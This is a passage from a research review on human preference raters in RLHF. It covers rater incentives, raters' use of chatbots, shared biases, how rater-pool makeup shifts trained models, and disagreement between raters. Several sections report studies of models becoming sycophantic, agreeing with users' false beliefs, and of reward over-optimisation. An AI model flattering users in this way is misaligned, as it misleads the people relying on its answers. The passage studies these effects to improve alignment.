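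Outlier's monitoring, including the trackers described in noyb's complaints, records activity more directly than care. It can detect that someone left the computer or pasted in a paragraph, but not whether a rater who spent ten minutes on a page understood it. Outlier's *a better way to pay* advertises a display of earnings that updates during a project, so raters get constant feedback about money.

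### When raters use AI tools

Raters can use a language model to finish quickly without answering at random. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to shorten abstracts of medical papers, then looked for signs of AI use with keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

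A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the rate of LLM use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making copying harder cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but more alike. Forbidding AI also had a drawback, because the workers' own summaries tended to leave out more of the essential information.

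Those percentages are out of date. Language models have become much better since 2023, so they are more tempting to use and their text is probably harder to recognise. Platforms have also become stricter. Cox reported in 2026 that people training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The problem has therefore reached the people who train leading models, but the firings don't show how many others use AI without getting caught.

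The two studies also dealt with writing tasks, which produce text that an investigator can inspect. A preference label is a single click, so it leaves no such text if a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict. Project Lily's contractors have to justify their choices in writing, which gives a reviewer more to check, but a chatbot can write the justification too.

Liu's checks would probably not catch a rater who uses a chatbot. The chatbot would pass the self-consistency test if it gave the same verdict each time, and the test of agreement with experts if it judged roughly as an expert would. Its labels might even be more accurate than a hurried person's. But the developer would be paying for human judgement and getting AI feedback from an unknown model, and the labels would be nearly worthless as evidence of what people think.

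### Testing pay on preference raters

The evidence that bonuses can improve effort comes from tasks such as proofreading, and the evidence on AI use comes from summarising, so applying either to people who rank chatbot answers is an inference. The accounts of Outlier concern more similar work, but they describe incentives without measuring label quality. A direct test would randomly assign preference raters to different time limits and pay rules on the same set of comparisons. Repeated items would measure consistency, and answers with planted errors would catch raters who are consistent because they always follow the same shortcut. Training a separate reward model on each group's labels would then show whether any differences in the labels affect the model.

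The test doesn't need to be large. Suppose one pay rule leads raters to be careful 90% of the time and another 80%. With δ at 0.1, they would repeat their answers 90.5% and 86% of the time. About 800 repeated comparisons in each group would detect that gap in four experiments out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would need 40 raters doing 20 repeated items each, or somewhat more because one person's answers are not independent.

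## Why errors shared by many raters survive averaging

A developer can offset raters' random errors by buying more labels, but more labels don't correct a shortcut that many raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and 94% of raters split evenly between them. If the other 6% choose by coin flip, the labels still split evenly on average. If they always choose the longer answer, it gets 53% of the labels on average, whether the developer buys a thousand or a million.

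Raters can err in the same direction because they often share instructions, a vendor and a deadline. InstructGPT's raters all put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when labelling training data because the instructions told them to. Raters short of time may all skip the same fact-checks and favour whichever answer sounds more certain.

### From shifted labels to a shifted model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what a shared error does to a trained model. They are interested in distress, but the algebra applies to any cause. Let p be the share of labels that would favour answer y under ordinary conditions. Let f be the share of labels that raters give under conditions that change their choices, and d the amount by which those conditions raise the chance of choosing y. The average is then

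(1 − f)p + f(p + d) = p + fd

The size of a shared error does not depend on the number of labels. If a fraction f = 0.20 of raters shift towards answer y by an average of d = 0.15, an even preference of 0.50 becomes 0.53, and more labels only give a more precise estimate of 0.53. An instruction that nudges every rater three percentage points towards the longer answer has the same effect on the average as 6% of raters always choosing the longer answer, so a researcher cannot tell from the average alone which happened. If the conditions push some raters towards y and others equally far away from it, d is zero and the errors do no more harm than random noise.

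Majority voting makes a shared bias worse. If two answers are equally good but each rater has a 53% chance of choosing y, the majority of five raters chooses y 56% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 73% of the time.

A reward model that fits these labels exactly sets the gap between the two scores to the logarithm of the odds. At 0.50 the gap is 0, and at 0.53 it is log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. In the exact solution of the training objective, the odds of y against the other answer are then multiplied by

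exp(0.12/λ)

where λ is the price of drifting from the starting model, written β in the earlier formulas. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3 times, so two answers that were equally likely now appear in a ratio of 77 to 23. If λ is 1, the odds rise by only 13%, and if λ is 0.05, they rise elevenfold.

A shift of this size rarely overturns a clear preference. It changes which answer ranks higher only if the less popular one would otherwise have had between 47% and 50% of the labels. But if the same bias appears in thousands of close comparisons, the model can learn it as a habit, such as writing at length or sounding certain. The strength of that habit is harder to predict, because a real reward model fits many comparisons at once and training only approximates the exact solution.

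Checks of agreement and self-consistency can miss errors that many raters share, and so can testing the reward model on held-out labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test cannot reveal a shared error if the same group of raters supplied both the training labels and the held-out ones. A reward model that has learned the error would score better than one that hasn't.

### When raters come in clusters

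Raters at the same site may also judge more alike than raters at different sites. This makes their labels less informative, but it doesn't by itself move the expected average. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same cluster. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters give one label each and work in clusters of 200. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on an even split grows from 3 percentage points to 14.

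If f and d are zero, these clustered labels are still right on average, meaning repeated datasets would err equally often in each direction. But a developer usually has only one dataset, which could be several points off by chance. Hiring more people at the same five sites would barely help, because even an unlimited number of them would provide no more information than 50 independent raters. Adding new sites would reduce this chance error, but it would reduce the shift fd only if conditions at the new sites were different.

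The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has measured it directly among RLHF raters.

### Raters' preference for agreement

The best-supported example of a bias shared by raters is a preference for answers that agree with the user. The resulting behaviour in models is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and then used those features to predict the raters' choices.

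The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Any single feature changed the chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and raters also favoured truthful answers. A 6-point lean is small for one comparison, but it would turn an even choice into a 56% preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With λ at 0.1, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 11.

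A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters had not written the questions, so they weren't defending their own stated beliefs. They also had no internet access to check facts, so the result may partly reflect their lack of knowledge.

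Five people judged each pair. Sharma and colleagues suggest that combining more people's preferences could improve the preference model, but that works only if most raters recognize the misconception.

Some kinds of sycophancy decreased when Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too. The preference model had learned partly from AI judgements, although these covered harmlessness, and people had judged helpfulness.

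Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, help explain the mixed results. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. If this average is positive and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, endorsing answers get higher scores on average. Weak optimisation then makes the language model more sycophantic on that prompt.

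Answers that endorse a mistake can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than answers that correct it. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in five pairs and 5% of the time in a sixth. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the first five and −2.94 in the last, so the average is −0.15 and the correcting answers score higher on average. Training also has few endorsing answers to amplify if the starting model almost always corrects the mistake.

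To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the best-scoring of several answers raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. This supports the link between reward and behaviour, but the researchers did not trace the scores back to raters. A reward model may also score a false answer higher because it hasn't learned the fact.

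Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters sometimes favour answers that agree with the user because they share the user's false belief. If so, this preference should be stronger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. They do not test this, but a developer could by giving half of the comparisons to someone other than the prompt's author.

They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In theory, this correction changes the trained model as little as possible while stopping training from increasing sycophancy. It requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the endorsement, and developers can apply such a penalty only to shared errors they already know about.

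### Which datasets reward agreement

Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is often right too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied it to three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which includes the data Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, where users of an open platform vote on answers; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries and is meant for studying differences in values.

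The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Overall gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
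| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was appropriate. In HH-RLHF it was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which weakens the broad explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But a model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong.

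Chatbot Arena's voters, who are members of the public rather than hired crowdworkers, leaned most strongly towards users with invalid moral claims, so low pay and deadlines can't be the main explanation for that lean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point instead to who gives the ratings, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge. They suggest using more representative groups of annotators and checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. However, the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor, and they did not train models on the labels.

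A separate experiment in the same paper tracked the effect of a consistent bias during training, using an AI judge instead of human raters. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model with a scoring guide that emphasised it and another with a guide that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained with the first kind of guide agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the others. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment covers only one model, but it shows that a consistent bias in the scores can have a growing effect as training continues.

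### Over-optimising the reward model

Training can also go wrong when the labels are perfect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and later fell, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

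One of their methods generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in true score followed

R = k(a − bk)

where a and b are fitted constants and k measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting model. (k is the square root of the KL divergence, the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty.) By this formula, the gain peaks at k = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it. More labels improved the true score, and a drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

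Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Simple random noise cannot explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would still raise the true score, only by less than the reward model predicted.

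*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed a similar curve. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

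√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is large enough, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 22%. Allowing much more drift than the data supports risks over-optimisation.

Neither Gao's experiments nor Aouad's include errors that raters share. Gao's labels are correct by construction, and Aouad and colleagues assume that the noise in each label is independent. Gao and colleagues say that the mismatch between labels and what people really want is another source of over-optimisation, but their experiments leave it out. More labels help a reward model predict raters' choices, including any mistakes they share. A smaller drift penalty then lets the trained model follow those mistakes further.

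### The hypothesis that distress shifts ratings

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distress among raters could cause a shared error. They propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and take longer to turn to practical advice. A model trained on their ratings would then respond this way too, especially to users in distress. This hypothesis is untested. The 20% of labels and the 15-point shift in the worked example are illustrative, not measured.

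Distress from two sources could affect the ratings. Raters might carry it over from other tasks, if a vendor moves the same people between labelling violent text and ranking answers. They might also encounter disturbing material while ranking, in prompts about abuse, self-harm or a crisis. Carried-over distress should make ratings depend on a rater's earlier assignments, perhaps with a delay, while exposure during ranking should make ratings drift within a session as disturbing prompts accumulate.

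The evidence of psychological injury comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show how distress changes a choice between two answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on research suggesting that people use their feelings as information when they judge, and that distress makes people seek comfort. But distressed raters might also become numb, or tire of emotional language and prefer brisk answers. If raters react differently, much of the effect on their average rating could cancel out.

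The paper makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their total exposure to disturbing content.
- The emotional style is strongest in answers about trauma or loneliness and weakest in answers to neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or referrals.
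- On prompts where it is unclear whether to refuse or offer support, affected models offer support more often and give fewer formulaic refusals.

Only the first prediction is about raters. The others concern models' answers, so they could come true for other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with training for general warmth, which they assume would make answers equally warmer on all topics. But a company could also train its model to be especially warm towards people in distress, which would produce the pattern in the second prediction even if the raters were calm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also list voice features, system prompts, later training and users' tendency to see emotions in a model as other possible explanations for differences in emotional style.

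Their proposed pilot can't settle the question either. It would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, on 200 prompts with five answers each. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu's preference training, so any trace of human distress in those ratings would be indirect at best. The pilot is meant to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it cannot show what caused any difference.

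To test whether raters' choices drift after disturbing tasks, researchers would need records that vendors rarely publish: who gave each rating and when, what that person had worked on before, and how long they had gone without a break. They could then compare each person's choices before and after such tasks, controlling for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions. Stable choices would make the hypothesis less likely, but drift could also come from tiredness or practice, so isolating the effect of distress would require a controlled experiment. The experiment could randomly assign raters to neutral or disturbing material before they rank the same answers, although deliberately upsetting people requires ethical review.

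The effect of exposure is much easier to detect when we know which raters were exposed. If exposure shifted choices by 15 percentage points on evenly matched pairs, about 170 independent labels per group would be enough to detect the shift 80% of the time. Comparing two pools of labels, one with the diluted 3-point shift and one without it, would take about 4,300 independent labels from each pool, or about 90,000 from each if the raters were as strongly clustered as in the example above.

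The same records could reveal more ordinary shared errors without exposing anyone to anything. A vendor that shortens a time limit, as the Gemini rater described, could compare ratings of similar answers before and after the change, ideally alongside ratings from a group whose limit stayed the same. If only the hurried raters began to favour longer or more confident answers, the developer would have found a shared error that more time could reduce.

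## How the makeup of the rater pool changes the trained model

Raters can also lean the same way because of who they are. If most of a pool finds a certain kind of joke harmless, they will favour answers containing it however much time they have. There is fairly good evidence that different groups of people rate answers differently, and some evidence from small models that training on their ratings makes models behave differently. Researchers have also claimed that this difference makes a model better or worse aligned, but whether alignment suffers depends on what the ratings are for.

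### How labour markets choose the raters

Developers often don't choose the makeup of their rater pool, because they offer a job at a certain rate in certain countries and take the people who accept it and pass the tests. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites earlier research that found about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, people aged 25 to 34 predominated, and Anthropic's annotators were largely white. The OpenAI figures probably come from the anonymous survey of InstructGPT's raters, which 19 people answered, so half would be nine or ten people. These figures are a poor guide to OpenAI's current projects, which are far larger.

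*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a FAccT paper on documenting who labels data, collects evidence on who does crowdwork and why. The work attracts people who have to stay at home because of children or poor health. More than 60% of crowdworkers in the United States were women, while in most of the world they were disproportionately men. In poorer countries, they tended to be young, educated and from the upper ranks of local society. A client that moves a project abroad to save money may therefore unintentionally change the share of women in its pool.

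Some platforms also let clients exclude whole countries, and a platform can leave a country, as Remotasks did in Kenya. Either way, the pool loses that country's raters regardless of how they judge.

### Rating gaps between groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the research platform Prolific. Each person read five prompts, each with a model's answer, and rated the answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, with an average of 3.1 raters per pair. In 85% of cases, the people who rated the same pair did not all give the same rating.

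Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, where odds are the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so. The table lists all the significant gaps, and its last column converts them into shares of ratings, assuming that 40% of the comparison group agrees that an answer has the quality in question.

| Raters and comparison group | Quality | Change in odds | Share that agrees, if the comparison group's share is 40% |
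|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | −18% | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | −21% | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 46% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Sensitive | +58% | 51% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Emotionally aware | +44% | 49% |
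| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 28% |

Chance probably doesn't explain all of these gaps. Of the 70 differences the analysis estimated, about three or four would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and fewer than one would have a p-value of 0.01 or less. The analysis found seven significant differences, all with p-values of 0.01 or less. But the toxicity gap between men and women, with a p-value of 0.002, would not pass a strict correction for 70 tests. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

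Ali and colleagues used material that was likely to make men and women disagree. The prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which they sometimes instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as a supporter of equality. Men and women may differ less when they rate answers on less contentious subjects, such as tax law.

### What a group average says about one rater

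These gaps are too small to predict much about an individual rater. If 40% of women and 35% of men call an answer toxic, gender explains about 0.2% of the variation in who does. Ali and colleagues also found a great deal of disagreement about toxicity within each group. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.38 among both women and men, and in the other groups it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black raters.

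In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographic traits help predict how a person labels toxic content. They started with models that learn how each annotator labels, then added components for the annotator's demographic groups, but this did not significantly improve the predictions. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members.

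This is consistent with the rating gaps, because a difference too small to predict one person's rating can still move an average over thousands of ratings. If a developer's pool went from 60% women to 30%, "toxic" ratings would become 1.4 percentage points less common, based on the shares above. That is about half the 3-point shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of a shared error.

Relevant experience can matter more than membership of a demographic group. Díaz and colleagues cite a project in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists led to better hate-speech models. In another, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods labelled images from gang-involved young people's tweets, and their labels differed markedly from those of social-work graduate students trained for the task. A developer who filled quotas for age, gender and ethnicity could still miss raters with this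 kind of experience.

One alternative is to ask raters what shaped a particular judgement. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowdworkers describe their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of a job advert and a beauty advert, marked the passages that mattered to them and noted which parts of their identity were relevant.

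Some raters changed their minds. One woman called the job advert "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent non-native speakers. She also wrote that the beauty advert could make people on low incomes feel excluded, but labelled this comment "gender", so even a rater's own account of her reasons can be misleading as data. Others wrote only a word or two, which the researchers interpret as a way of avoiding the emotional effort. In follow-up interviews, some raters said the exercise had brought back painful memories or made them feel guilty about their advantages.

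The exercise took 32 minutes on average. At £9 an hour, that comes to about £4.80 for judgements on two texts. By comparison, Ali's participants typically gave 25 ratings in about ten minutes. Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the adverts without the exercise. The questions about identity came before the ratings, so they may have made identity seem more important than it is in ordinary rating work.

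### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues tested whether differences between groups' ratings carry over to a trained model. They used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models on the ratings of different groups, with the same number of ratings from each group. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and little or no prior safety training. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

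Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, or about five more answers in every hundred, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant. Each appeared on only one of the two measures. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

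These effects are fairly small. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between the models trained on men's and women's ratings.

The rating gaps don't fully explain the differences between the models. DPO learns only which of two answers got the higher rating, so if conservatives rated every answer one point higher than liberals did, both groups would produce the same pairs. For the models to differ, the groups must have ranked some answers differently, or differences in leniency must have affected how ratings were converted into pairs. The average gaps in the table don't show which happened.

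Ali and colleagues stress that the effects were consistent across the seven models, but every model in a comparison learned from the same two sets of ratings, so the models are not independent tests of whether the groups differ. The study had 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Each participant received a random selection of the 1,761 pairs, so the two groups in a comparison probably rated partly different answers. A new sample of raters might produce a larger gap or no gap.

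Using GPT-4o-mini as the scorer is a bigger problem for any claim about alignment. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers. Its random mistakes would affect both groups' models alike, but the way it scores emotional awareness may be closer to how liberal or White raters would. In that case, a model trained on conservatives' ratings would score lower even if it were exactly as emotionally aware as conservatives wanted. To check, researchers would need members of both groups to judge both models. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the groups would have different standards. If both preferred the same model, the ratings used to train it were probably more useful.

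### Whether keeping every rating works better

In the same study, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of combining ratings from people who disagreed. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The second column below is calculated from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

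| Rule | Toxicity labels left for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only pairs on which all raters agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

The comparison does not appear to have held the amount of data constant. Ali and colleagues say they used the same number of ratings from each demographic group, but they mention no such adjustment for this comparison, and they note that requiring full agreement left fewer examples. Keeping every rating left about three times as many labels as majority vote and about twenty times as many as full agreement.

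Using one person's rating is a rough check on this, because it leaves the labels unaggregated but cuts their number to 1,761, the same as with majority vote. Toxicity then fell by 0.146, slightly less than with majority vote, so much of the 53% advantage may come from having more labels.

Averaging the ratings left as many labels as majority vote but reduced toxicity 45% more. Suppose three people rate an answer 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity. The majority vote is 2, but the average is 3, which reflects the strong objection. With about three raters and five options, there is also often no majority, and majority vote then picks at random. Averaging does not preserve disagreement, however, since ratings of 1 and 5 give the same result as two ratings of 3. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using the strength of people's ratings than for training on their disagreement, which other methods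 do more directly.

Ali and colleagues also found that the five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no version of the same ratings. This comparison has a similar flaw, because the yes-or-no version left out all the neutral ratings.

### Raters' English and the word "delve"

Chatbots became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Some writers suggested that the overuse came from raters in Africa, whose English might use these words more often.

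Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for such words in a small Llama model from Meta. They had two versions of the model, one from before preference training and one from after, continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. The two versions also differed in other training, but Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause.

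Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people to choose between paired abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. To resemble the raters AI companies hire, they drew 90% of the participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After removing 187 people who had failed attention checks, rushed or completed too few items, they found that 52.4% of choices favoured the abstract with more of the words. This small preference would still multiply the odds of the favoured text by 2.6 if training solved its objective exactly with a drift penalty of 0.1.

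The lean is uncertain. It is significant in a simple test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between items, but its published test compares the 52.4% with zero rather than 50%. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not significant.

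The experiment can't settle the dispute over dialect either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward say that research has not yet substantiated the dialect explanation, and they suggest two others. One is that raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. The other is that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If skimming is the cause, giving raters more time might help, but hiring in other countries would not.

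"Delve" is hard to study now because people recognise it as an AI word. In their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward found that when an item featured "delve", participants preferred the abstract without the overused words. They removed "delve" and 20 similar words for the later experiment. Even so, when one abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the other pairs. Raters who helped to create the overuse of such words may not have had this aversion.

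### When all the answers are alike

A more varied pool makes no difference if raters never see answers they would disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every reply shown is secular, a rater who wanted a religious one can only choose among them, and the label doesn't record that preference.

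Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, or individual freedom and material security. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models writing in English almost always leaned towards the secular and individualist side, which matched only 41% of people's scores. Some of the variation between people is due to chance, because each person saw only 20 of the 60 prompts and a score on one pair of values rested on roughly seven choices.

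Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn the missing values through training. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset that *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced to study differences between raters. It has 1,500 participants from many countries, includes samples matched to the British and American censuses, and links each rating to the rater's profile. Zhang and colleagues replaced the participants' choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition, as if everyone in the pool wanted the same thing.

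Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers barely changed the models, although those answers came from 21 different systems. The trained models beat the untrained ones on the chosen value only about half the time. When the researchers instead had a single model write four answers with diverse values, the trained models won 70% to 90% of the time. The judge was right on 78% to 86% of hand-labelled examples, but the same judge was used in both conditions, so its errors don't explain the difference.

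Ali's results might not apply as strongly elsewhere, because the answers in the study ranged by design from patriarchal to egalitarian. This gave men and women more to disagree about than a typical set of answers from one commercial chatbot would. With more uniform answers, the same raters might have produced nearly identical models.

Zhang and colleagues used the diverse answers to build the Community Alignment dataset. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

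| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Median comparisons per rater | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

HH does not record which rater gave which label, so nobody can use it to compare groups of raters. PRISM does, but only one person rated the answers to each prompt, so if two groups gave different ratings, they might have had different standards or asked about different things. Community Alignment includes prompts that many people rated, which makes it possible to separate these explanations.

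### What the pool should match

Whether a skewed pool harms alignment depends on which of Coyne's roles its raters play. When they check facts, a gap between groups' ratings means that at least one group is wrong more often, and the developer needs to find out which. When they apply the company's policy, the pool's makeup matters only if some groups understand or apply that policy less well. When they stand in for the public, whether as evidence or as decision-makers, an unrepresentative pool gives the wrong result. For example, an all-male pool would probably find fewer answers toxic than the public would.

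In Ali and colleagues' group comparison, women's ratings led to less toxic models than men's did. This does not support their conclusion that inclusive approaches improve safety, because a developer who cared only about lowering the toxicity score could take it as a reason to stop hiring men. Including men needs another justification, such as the aim of reflecting the whole public's view.

A pool that matches the public is hard to hire. Community Alignment paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, far above many platform rates. Even so, the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contain only 2,215 of its 3,603 annotators.

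A developer can correct some imbalance afterwards by giving more weight to ratings from under-represented groups. This can't help with groups that the platform never hired, and it makes the results less precise. Only 4% of Ali's participants were over 60. If the developer wanted that group to count for 25%, each of its ratings would need about eight times the weight of anyone else's, and the whole pool would provide about as much information as an unweighted pool half its size.

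## What disagreement between raters means

Giving some people's ratings more weight only helps if the ratings express what those people think. Suppose one rater scores a chatbot's answer about a politician 80 out of 100 for helpfulness and another scores it 30. One of them may have skimmed it. They may have understood "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as supportive. Perhaps neither had a view until they had to give a number. Or they may want different things from a chatbot. The developer sees the same two numbers in every case, but the gap is evidence about people's values only in the last one.

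Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out what their ratings contain before deciding how to combine them. They build on decades of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion to report.

### Four causes and their tests

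Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real preference. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it can change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example when a rater misunderstands it. A genuine preference stays fairly stable.

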